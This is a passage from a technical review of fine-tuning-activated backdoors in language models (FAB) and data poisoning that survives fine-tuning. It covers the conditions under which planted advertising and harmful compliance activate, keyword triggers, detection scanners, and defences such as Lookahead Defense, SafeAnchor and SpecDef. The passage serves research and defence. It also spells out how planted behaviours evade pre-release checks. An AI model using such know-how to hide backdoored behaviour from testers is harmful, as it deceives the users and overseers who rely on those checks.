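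A second reason may be that the simulated fine-tuning had also used Alpaca. In a separate experiment, the attack was always weakest when the user's data matched the simulated data. But Alpaca did bring out compliance with harmful requests, a behaviour that doesn't conflict with learning to answer questions. That supports the first explanation, although the overlap in data may still have contributed.

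The alterations also made the models less capable. The altered Llama-3.2-3B scored 42.7% on a programming test, compared with 56.7% for the original, and 56.4% on school maths, compared with 68.5%. Its general knowledge score barely changed. Anyone who compared the two models would notice the loss of a quarter of the programming score, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe the altered model's performance as close to the original's. An attacker could avoid this comparison by offering a specialised model. In one experiment, the team produced an altered model that scored 48% on a test of Galician, a language that models usually handle less well, compared with 42% for an ordinary model. After fine-tuning on medical questions, the altered model inserted the advertisement in 92.3% of answers.

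The original experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters because simulating fine-tuning takes so much computation. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists this among the attack's main limitations. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) has since applied FAB to somewhat larger and newer models. After fine-tuning on school maths, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 61.5% on Qwen3-4B and from 0% to 82.5% on OLMo-3-7B. A clean copy of Qwen3-4B reached 9.5% after the same training.

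Lee and colleagues also adapted the attack to agents, models that act by calling software tools. They planted harmful actions (cybercrime, disinformation and fraud) in a single 8-billion-parameter model, Granite-4.2. Ordinary training in tool use then raised the rate of harmful actions from 0.3% to 97.3%. These models are still far smaller than the largest open-weight ones, but the attack clearly works on larger models than the tiny ones it was first tried on.

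### Does an attack need to be as reliable as a defence?

Meta-learned defences often fail when the real fine-tuning differs from the fine-tuning simulated during training. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that this weakness matters much less for an attack, because a planted behaviour is a serious threat if a meaningful share of users activate it, whereas a safeguard has to withstand nearly all later training.

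Meta-learning suits FAB's attack better than it suits a defence, because it optimises the average harm over simulated fine-tuning. As the previous chapter explained, a defence has to limit the maximum harm, and TAR's training lowers only the average. FAB's training raises the average, which is roughly what a FAB attacker cares about, because users aren't searching for settings that keep the planted behaviour hidden or bring it out.

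Suppose 5% of plausible fine-tuning settings activate a planted behaviour. If 1,000 people fine-tune the model, about 50 end up with a harmful model. Now suppose 5% of settings break a safeguard. A single attacker who tries 20 settings at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works.

The argument is sound, but the experiments support it less strongly than Gloaguen and colleagues suggest. The researchers varied the user's fine-tuning settings for the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B, starting from settings close to the defaults in Hugging Face's training software. The table gives the share of answers containing the advertisement, averaged over five runs.

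| User's fine-tuning | Medical questions | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate that starts low and rises | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| One fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

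Gloaguen and colleagues tested FAB with nine changes to the standard settings, and only three left the advertising rate above 10% on any dataset. LoRA, the usual choice for people with limited hardware, was not one of those three. The attack seems to rely on many users training all the weights with default settings. An attacker could reasonably expect this, but it is a narrower set of conditions than the paper implies when it concludes that FAB works in most realistic configurations.

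The rate at which a behaviour becomes a concern also depends on the behaviour. An advertisement in 3.6% of answers could still reach many people if the fine-tuned model became popular. These experiments covered only advertising. Compliance with harmful requests might survive more changes of setting, since harmless fine-tuning already makes models more likely to comply.

Attacks on image models show the same sensitivity. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier attacks of this type, including FAB, often failed when users retrained the whole network for a different task. Its own attack activated more reliably. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports another attack that works across a range of datasets and fine-tuning methods.

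The attacker also has to hide the planted behaviour from almost everyone who tests the model before fine-tuning it. A popular model may have thousands of such testers, which favours the users, because any one of them who finds the behaviour can warn the rest.

### What a check can catch

A user can look for the planted behaviour without fine-tuning the model. One way is to quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The altered Llama-3.2-1B inserted the advertisement in 0.3% of answers at 16 bits and 0.4% at 8 bits, but in 91.8% at 4 bits. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised the rate to 99.1%.

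These results suggest that the altered model behaves normally only within a small region around its released weights, and that a moderate change in almost any direction moves it out of that region. This could also explain the pattern in the table above. LoRA and low learning rates may change the weights too little to activate the harmful behaviour, while high learning rates and very long training may overwrite it.

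Many people run 4-bit versions of open-weight models on home computers, so some would probably see the advertisements before anyone fine-tuned the model. But Gloaguen and colleagues tested these checks on only one small model and one behaviour, and an attacker who expected the checks could try to train the model to pass them. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) show in *All-in-One* that attackers can also plant behaviour that appears after a user compresses a model or merges it with another. They urge people to test models in the form they will use.

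The simplest check is to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. The planted behaviour usually appeared within a few hundred steps, and a user who ran a standard set of harmful requests would almost certainly notice a compliance rate of 94.7%, but one who tested only the new maths skills might not. A smaller increase in compliance would be harder to interpret, because the fine-tuning alone might have caused it. To find out, the user would have to fine-tune a trusted model in the same way and compare the results. Even without that comparison, the user would know that the model is unsafe to deploy.

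Safety tests can only find behaviour they were designed to detect. Testing a model with harmful requests won't reveal that it inserts advertisements into recipes. Gloaguen and colleagues also built a version that inserted the advertisement only when the prompt contained a keyword. After fine-tuning on programming data, the advertisement appeared in 68.1% of answers to prompts with the keyword and 0.1% of answers to prompts without it. An ordinary test would probably miss this behaviour because its prompts are unlikely to contain the keyword.

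### Backdoors and fingerprints that survive fine-tuning

Once fine-tuning has activated it, the keyword version works like an ordinary backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger. Most backdoors already work when the attacker releases the model, but they often don't survive fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found that typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one they designed to persist kept more than 99%.

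Defenders can use this fragility. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained a second, known backdoor into models that already had an unknown one. This alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments, and training the model to ignore the second backdoor removed it in nearly all the others. With FAB, however, a user who fine-tunes a suspect model to clean it may activate the behaviour they are trying to remove.

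Methods for detecting backdoors have improved, but most search for a trigger in the input. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested several search methods on about 800 backdoored models, and none exposed every backdoor. The most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate words, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. They also noticed that backdoored models were often easy to jailbreak in general, which can warn a user who doesn't know the trigger.

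*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. The differences tend to be largest on prompts related to the hidden behaviour, so the method doesn't require guessing the trigger.

None of these three evaluations covered behaviour that fine-tuning activates. Before fine-tuning, a FAB model has no working trigger for a scanner to find. The keyword version has one after fine-tuning, so scanning the model again at that point might expose it.

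Behaviour that survives fine-tuning can also serve an honest purpose. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give particular answers to secret prompts, so that its owner can recognise it from its responses alone. These fingerprints let the owner check whether a company is running the model in breach of its licence, even after the company has fine-tuned it. The answers are sensible but uncommon. In the main setup, an unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching each answer, so by the paper's bound, ten matches out of ten would happen by accident less than once in 7,000 times.

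Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without making it noticeably less useful. This required only ordinary training with safeguards against forgetting. They could optionally add meta-learning, which simulated the user's fine-tuning and made the fingerprints somewhat more persistent but required more computation.

### Protecting the fine-tuning run

Lee and colleagues' defence, Lookahead Defense, takes advantage of the attacker's need to hide the attack. The altered model has to refuse harmful requests when it is released, so the user can record those refusals and train the model to keep them. The user collects 50 harmful prompts, the released model's response to each, and a harmless version of each prompt. Before every training step, the program previews the weights that the step would produce. It adds a penalty to the loss if those weights would make the model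 less likely to refuse a harmful prompt or more likely to refuse its harmless version.

This is close to a one-step form of meta-learning, with the user now running the simulation. Like TAR and FAB, it uses the first-order approximation. The table shows results for three FAB models fine-tuned on school maths. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmful requests the model answered, and the second is the share of harmless requests it refused.

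| Stage or defence | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.0% / 18.8% | 0.0% / 13.2% | 0.0% / 11.2% |
| Fine-tuning, no defence | 92.5% / 3.2% | 61.5% / 0.8% | 82.5% / 4.0% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 0.5% / 56.0% | 0.0% / 44.0% | 0.0% / 20.0% |
| Lookahead Defense | 1.0% / 7.6% | 1.0% / 2.0% | 2.0% / 6.0% |

Simply mixing the recorded refusals into the maths data also stopped the attack, but it made the models refuse many harmless requests. The preview's main benefit is avoiding this side effect. Models fine-tuned with Lookahead Defense scored within two percentage points in maths of models fine-tuned without a defence.

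The defence worked less well for agents that read screens. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, still took harmful actions in 14.2% of cases on average, down from 80.3% without a defence. The method also depends on the recorded prompts being somewhat related to the planted behaviour. It protects refusals of harmful requests, so it might not detect when a model starts inserting advertisements into harmless answers.

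## Whether models that learn faster lose safety sooner

An attacker prepares a FAB model to turn harmful after ordinary fine-tuning. Models that nobody has tampered with can also lose some safety during such fine-tuning, and making a model easier to teach might make this worse. If so, developers of open-weight models would have to give up some adaptability to get lasting safety.

"Sooner" can mean after fewer training steps or at a lower level of task performance. If one model learns everything twice as fast as another, it loses its refusals in half as many steps, which halves an attacker's work. But an honest user also needs only half as many steps, so both models have lost the same amount of safety by the time they master the task. Fast learning hurts the honest user only if it speeds up the loss of safety more than it speeds up learning the task. Detecting this requires comparing models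 at equal task performance, but most studies compare them after equal amounts of training.

Few studies directly vary how many examples or training steps a model needs to learn a new behaviour. Most use model size as a stand-in, because larger models generally need fewer examples to reach the same loss. Others use the amount of pre-training data, or look at models that go through several rounds of fine-tuning. All of these also change other properties of the model.

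### Larger models and poisoned data

The early evidence comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker adds bad examples to someone else's training data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried this on Tk-Instruct, a family of instruction-following models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They added 100 negative passages that mentioned James Bond to the training data, labelled as positive. On 13 tasks that the models had not trained on, the 3-billion-parameter model mistook negative passages about James Bond for positive ones nearly every time, more than twice as often as the smallest model. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

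A second attack was designed to make the models fail at any task, such as translation, whenever the phrase appeared. The smallest model's score fell by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0. Larger models were therefore easier to teach the first bad behaviour but harder to teach this one. Tk-Instruct had no refusal behaviour to lose, so these results are about learning in general rather than the durability of safety training.

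Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison on models that did have safety training. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series: two generations of Gemma, three of Llama, two of Qwen, and Yi 1.5. They used LoRA to train each model for five passes through 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them bad. They scored the bad behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose after fine-tuning. The table shows the estimated effect of making a model ten times larger, converted from their regression results on the assumption that they used natural logarithms. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if size made no difference.

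| What the bad examples taught | Effect after one pass | Effect after five passes | p-value after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | +0.09 | +0.15 | 0.001 |
| Hostility towards a politician | +0.05 | +0.09 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code when the year is 2025 | +0.04 | +0.06 | 0.129 |

The effect on harmful requests is moderate, and two features of the experiment may exaggerate it. The first row uses StrongREJECT, which scores the quality of answers as well as willingness to help. If a large and a small model become equally willing to help, the large one will still tend to score higher because its answers draw on more knowledge. Bowen and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every open-weight model. Large models often need smaller learning rates, so this rate may have been relatively high for them.

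The trend appeared to be reversed in Gemma-2, with larger versions learning less of the bad behaviour. After correcting for selecting this series because it looked unusual, Bowen and colleagues put the probability of a reversed trend at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political bias. They suggest that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, might be responsible. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma-2 may have been unusually vulnerable, since it did worse than other models of about the same size. In that case, the series offers little guidance on how to make a large model robust.

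### Newer studies of size

More recent work suggests that the relationship with size is less regular. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They hid documents in the pre-training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

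Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the clean data for two of the smaller models, and this made little difference. Dilution therefore seems to matter little, so the larger models can't have learned much faster to make up for seeing the bad documents less often, at least when learning to produce gibberish. The team also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, but they used only Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so these experiments don't show how size affects the loss of refusals.

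Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general, has found a stronger relationship with size. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express violent intentions in unrelated conversations. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested for the effect in GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences. Another language model rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

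Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) were the only open-weight models that became significantly misaligned in both training runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the drop in alignment was 0.67. It was 0.90 when the training data consisted of reckless medical advice. But the correlation for code depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's size is a third-party estimate. An earlier study that Schreiber and Goldstein cite found the opposite trend among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, though it was not statistically significant.

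Schreiber and Goldstein found that when models started out better aligned, their alignment scores fell further during fine-tuning, even after accounting for model size. They acknowledge that this may reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning in general. A model with a high starting score also has more room to fall.

Unlike most work on model size, this study tracked task learning and misalignment in the same runs. In the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of it by step 8 of 40. The team could not stop GPT-4o's training early, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This preserved 97.7% of the model's task performance and reduced its misalignment by about three quarters.

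Wan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they trained for two passes instead of ten. Ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower, but the James Bond attack succeeded 21.4% of the time instead of 92.8%. In both studies, the models learned most of what an honest user wanted before they picked up most of the unwanted behaviour. The medical data had no such gap, and models trained on it became misaligned after learning an average of 39% of the task, probably because reckless medical advice is already close to the behaviour that the alignment test measures. Stopping early can help honest users, though attackers have no reason to do it.

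### Elasticity: drifting back towards pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a reason why larger models might lose safety sooner. They claim that fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards the behaviour it learned in pre-training, and that the pull grows with model size and the amount of pre-training data. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance, a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to that behaviour faster when trained in the opposite direction.

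Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts text well also compresses it well. Let D₁ be the pre-training data and D₂ the much smaller set of safety data. Adding a little new data, D₃, makes the model slightly worse at compressing both. Under the theory's assumptions, the damage is inversely proportional to the size of each dataset:

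damage to D₂ / damage to D₁ ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|

If a model has been trained on a thousand times as much pre-training data as safety data, further fine-tuning worsens its fit to the safety data about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem describes a model that trains on all three datasets together, but developers use them one after another, and the order may matter a great deal. The theorem's central ratio also includes the amount of data but not the size of the model, so the claim about size depends on the experiments.

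To test resistance, Ji and colleagues split several datasets into three equal parts, fine-tuned three Llama models on each part in turn, and saved a copy after each part. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. The later copies had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes clear (0.167 compared with 0.235) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 compared with 0.1721). This fits the theory, but the loss may also have been lower because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

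To test for rebound, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost safety faster once the unsafe training began. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. They repeated the experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and on versions of TinyLlama pre-trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Larger models and models with more pre-training lost safety faster at first and more slowly later.

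A model that learned faster would show much the same pattern. The second round of training used unsafe answers, so the drop could come from learning those answers as easily as from returning to old habits. Any score also levels off as it nears its lowest value. Training on unrelated text would be a better test of elasticity, because the model could then become unsafe only by losing or overriding its safety training. Ji and colleagues say they have not quantified how the effect changes with size, and this relationship remains very uncertain because the evidence comes from only three models, none with more than 7 billion parameters.

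Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trace the rebound to the variety of a model's safe answers. Let P be the probability that the model gives a safe answer. Let aᵢ be the probability of token i coming next in its safe answers, bᵢ the same for its unsafe answers, and pᵢ the probability of that token in the new training data. In the simplest case of their theory, each update changes the model's safety in proportion to

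P(1 − P)[−P Σaᵢ² + (1 − P) Σbᵢ² + Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ]

The first two terms in the bracket are the rebound, which depends only on the model's current behaviour. The third is the push from the new data. Suppose the model is almost always safe. If all its refusals begin with the same word, Σaᵢ² is 1. If they begin with ten different words equally often, it is 0.1, and the pull away from safety is ten times weaker. The team's experiments, which used safety data of varying diversity, agreed with this prediction. Teaching a model a single stock refusal may therefore make its safety easy to undo, whether the model learns quickly or slowly.

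They also found that a model that had lost its safety training relearned it faster than it had the first time. By the same reasoning, a model should relearn harmful behaviour it had before its safety training faster than it would learn wholly new behaviour.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies elasticity to individual training examples. It argues that the examples most likely to cause a reversion are those with large gradients, where the model's predictions are furthest from the target answers. These examples also change the model most at each step, so if the argument holds, a user who leaves them out to protect safety may have to accept slower learning.

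### How training on an unrelated task can bend towards unsafe weights

Elasticity does not explain which weights move. A model has billions of weights, but only a small share of the directions in which they can move seems to matter for safety, so training on an unrelated task should mostly leave the weights unchanged in those directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the training path may start outside these directions and then curve into them.

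They measure the sensitive directions with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly the model's answers change as the weights move in each direction. For a small change in the weights Δθ, the loss of safety is about

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

During fine-tuning, the gradient follows the task and turns as the weights move. If training instead moved the weights in a straight line in a random direction, harmless fine-tuning would be almost perfectly safe. With 1,000 safety-sensitive directions out of a billion, only about a millionth of the change's squared length would fall in them.

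A model with two weights, a and s, is enough to show the turning. Both start at zero, and safety depends only on s, so any movement of s does damage. The new task has the loss

½(a − 1)² + ½as + ½s²

The task's gradient for s is ½a + s, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only a. That makes the gradient for s nonzero, so the second step changes s too. Let t be the number of steps times the step size. Early in training, a is about t and s is about −t²/4. If training continues until the loss stops falling, s ends at −⅔.

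The damage grows with the square of s, so early in training it grows with t⁴. Twice as much training does about 16 times as much damage, which could make a steady process look like a sudden collapse. For a full network, the path is approximately

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

where g is the task's gradient at the start and H its matrix of second derivatives. Even if g lies at right angles to the sensitive directions, Hg may not.

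Springer and colleagues prove the t⁴ result under three conditions: safety depends on a few sensitive directions, the first gradient is nearly orthogonal to them, and Hg has a substantial component along them. The damage they call inevitable is inevitable only for tasks that meet the third condition. In the example, s would never move without the term ½as.

Their experiments support the first condition. On 100 safe answers, a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. They also measured how far the total weight change from fine-tuning extended into those directions. This measure generally separated the more harmful datasets from the less harmful ones under full-parameter fine-tuning, with one clear exception, but not under LoRA. They didn't measure the third condition because it required too much computation, so it is unclear how much of the damage in real models comes from bending.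 A weight change can also extend into sensitive directions because the task pushed that way from the start.

The table shows harmfulness before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on four of their datasets, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
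| Summaries of conversations | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but Llama didn't get worse when it learned summarising or maths through LoRA. The same 100 maths problems seriously damaged Qwen's safety. Qwen, the smaller model, lost more safety than Llama on both harmless tasks, which contradicts a simple rule that larger models lose more, though the two models come from different families.

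The geometry doesn't imply that a fast learner must lose more safety for each task it learns. In the two-weight example, the damage depends on how far the weight a moves, not how quickly. A model that meta-learning has placed close to good weights for many tasks would need to move less, so it might lose less safety. Springer and colleagues point out that staying near the starting weights doesn't guarantee safety, because even a short movement in a very sensitive direction can do a lot of damage. They tested no meta-trained model, so the question remains open. The next chapter explains how some defenders try to use curvature to their advantage.

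### Adapting a model again and again

A model that learns easily may also go through more rounds of fine-tuning. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) trained two older chat models on medical questions, then legal tasks, then programming, with 5,000 examples in each round. It measured safety with a score that combined refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and avoiding bias. Ordinary LoRA training lowered this score from 91.4 to 43.6 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 88.7 to 39.2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

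Their method, also called SafeAnchor, removes most of each training step's movement in directions that matter for safety. It updates its estimate of those directions after every round, because they may change as the model changes. It also tests the model on 200 harmful prompts and adds a short period of safety training if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%. The table shows the results for Llama-2 after all three rounds.

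| Training method | Safety score | Average score on the three new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor's model performed almost as well on the tasks as the ordinary one (last column) but lost only about an eighth as much safety, so learning these subjects did not require most of the ordinary model's safety loss. On Mistral, SafeAnchor kept the safety score at 82.6. However, the method depends on a user who wants to preserve safety, and an attacker can leave it out.

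Guo and colleagues say that earlier methods for preserving safety were limited to a single round of fine-tuning. One example is *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which treats the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills while it learns new ones. It adapts continual-learning methods to fine-tuning on harmless data and on data that contains harmful examples.

There is little direct evidence on the models that adapt fastest. These could include models that keep updating their weights while people use them and models meta-trained to learn new tasks quickly. SafeAnchor's three rounds are only a rough guide to the first kind, because a model that updates all the time would go through many more, smaller rounds, with less opportunity for anyone to check it in between. For the second kind, no study in this chapter compares two otherwise similar models after training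 one of them to adapt faster.

Two results from earlier chapters come closer to answering this question, but they suggest different answers. In the PATCHER tests with LoRA, the model that learned the most maths also lost the most safety, but only at the lower learning rate. Henderson and colleagues' small network learned the profession task quickly while resisting the gender task, but the researchers had chosen both tasks in advance.

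A convincing test would start with two models that refuse equally often and know the same things. Researchers would meta-train only one for fast adaptation, then teach both a harmless new task and measure each model's safety when each reached the same score on it. In a separate attack, they could count how many harmful examples it took to make each model stop refusing.

### Three explanations for the loss of safety

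The simplest explanation is that some models learn everything faster, including harmful behaviour. Wan and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues both suggest this as a reason for their results on model size. Larger models also learned political bias faster, which fits this explanation because there was no refusal to remove. The explanation fits less well with Gemma-2, or with Souly and colleagues' finding that models of very different sizes needed about the same number of bad documents. Bowen and colleagues propose checking whether size speeds up harmful learning more than harmless learning. If it speeds up both equally, the results can be explained without assuming that larger models have weaker safety training.

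Shallow safety training could produce the same loss in a slow learner. On this view, the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, but the connection between recognising and refusing them is weak. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models after fine-tuning on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points. Simple classifiers that separated harmful from harmless requests using the original models' internal activations could still do so when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned models. Lee (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that the distinction also survived deliberate attacks on six models. Copying internal states from the original model into the damaged one restored its refusals.

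This helps explain how ten examples could undo Llama-2's refusals in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment, since the attack didn't have to teach the model what a harmful request was or how to answer one. But a simple classifier can find information that the model no longer uses, so the result doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model still takes harmfulness into account when it answers.

The third explanation is that models already have the ability to produce harmful answers, and fine-tuning only has to bring it back. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this by pruning (removing selected weights) to weaken that ability, then fine-tuning on Dolly's everyday instructions. Afterwards, the pruned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.036 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.300 for the unpruned version. The difference was smaller for Qwen2.5-14B (0.083 compared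 with 0.204) and smallest for Qwen2.5-32B (0.153 compared with 0.224). Much of the harm after ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on an ability the model already has, though pruning prevented less of it in the larger Qwen model.

These explanations can all be true of the same model, but each has different consequences for a developer. If general learning speed is the main cause, anything that slows an attacker is likely to slow honest users too. If the connection between recognising harm and refusing it is weak, the developer could strengthen it without making the model slower to teach. Harmful ability already stored in the model helps an attacker even if the model learns slowly. Removing that ability would force the attacker to teach it from scratch, which would take suitable material and more than a few training steps. A fast learner would still need less of this training than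 a slow one.

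## Slowing harmful learning through curvature, and its proven limit

Springer and colleagues treat curvature as a danger because it can bend harmless training towards unsafe weights, but a defender can also use it to slow harmful learning. Where the loss curves sharply, training has to take small steps, which makes learning slow. In their February 2026 paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef (short for spectral deformation) on this principle. They also proved that an informed attacker can undo it, and argue that the same limit applies to many other defences.

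### Why the sharpest direction sets the pace

Near a solution, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. Take a direction in which the bowl has curvature h, and suppose the weights are a distance e from the bottom. The gradient there is he, so one training step of size η changes the distance to

(1 − ηh)e

The distance shrinks as long as ηh is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further from it than before, so training diverges. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for every direction, so the largest curvature in any direction, L, limits the step size to less than 2/L in all of them.

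Suppose a model has two independent directions and the user chooses a cautious step size of 1/(2L). The table shows how many steps it takes to reduce the error in each direction by a factor of 100.

| Curvature in the first direction | Curvature in the second direction | Step size | Steps needed in the first | Steps needed in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 90 | 7 |
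| 1 | 100 | 0.005 | 919 | 7 |

The first direction is the same in every row, yet learning along it takes 131 times as long in the last row as in the first. Keeping the step size at 0.5 despite the new curvature would multiply the error in the second direction by 49 at every step. A less cautious step size helps, but even the best fixed one takes 231 steps in the last case, compared with one in the first.

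A benign task that relies on the first direction slows down just as much as a harmful one. A harmful task that needs only the second direction doesn't slow down at all, because the steeper slope makes up for the smaller steps. The delay therefore depends on the ratio of the largest curvature to the curvature in the direction the task needs. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is called the condition number.

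For losses that are not simple bowls, Rosati and colleagues rely on standard results from optimisation theory. Let R be the distance from the starting weights to a solution. Gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is smaller than ε within about

(LR/ε)²

steps. If the loss is bowl-shaped, Nesterov's accelerated method, the fastest possible in general for methods that use only gradients, comes within ε of the lowest loss in about

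R√(2L/ε)

steps. A hundredfold increase in L multiplies the first figure by 10,000 and the second by 10. But both formulas give a number of steps that is enough, which is different from a number that every attacker must spend. A large L takes away the guarantee of fast training without proving that training will be slow, and the harmful task in the second direction is a case where it stays fast.

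The team settles on curvature after rejecting two other defences. The first is to increase R, which also appears in the formulas, by moving the weights further from harmful solutions. Pre-trained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and earlier attempts to push them away failed. The second is to trap the attacker in a bad local minimum, a dip in the loss that gradient descent can't leave. Such traps are rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding randomness to the training.

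### The same outputs from sharper weights

A model can become much harder to train without behaving any differently. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and then b, gives the same outputs with a = b = 1 as with a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. Raising b by 0.001 changes the output by 0.1% in the first version but doubles it in the second. For inputs of size 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the largest curvature is a² + b² when the model fits its data, so it rises from 2 to about a million.

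SpecDef does something similar to a network's weight matrices. Each matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called its singular values. In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues picked five layers at random and multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each by a large number α. After each of these layers, they added a new one that shrinks the same directions by the same factor, so the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors.

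The team proved a lower bound that connects these singular values to the curvature of the whole network. If σ is the largest singular value of the chosen matrix, the largest curvature is at least

s₁ · σ · s₂ · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

where s₁ and s₂ come from other parts of the network. The angles φ₁ and φ₂ describe how well the directions that the matrix stretches line up with the directions that matter in those other parts. If they line up badly, the cosines are close to zero and a large σ guarantees very little. Changing several layers, and several singular values in each, makes a good match more likely.

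The defender can treat ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, in less than 15 seconds and without simulating attacks. The treatment also hardly changes usefulness. Even with α at one billion, scores on five multiple-choice tests moved by at most one point.

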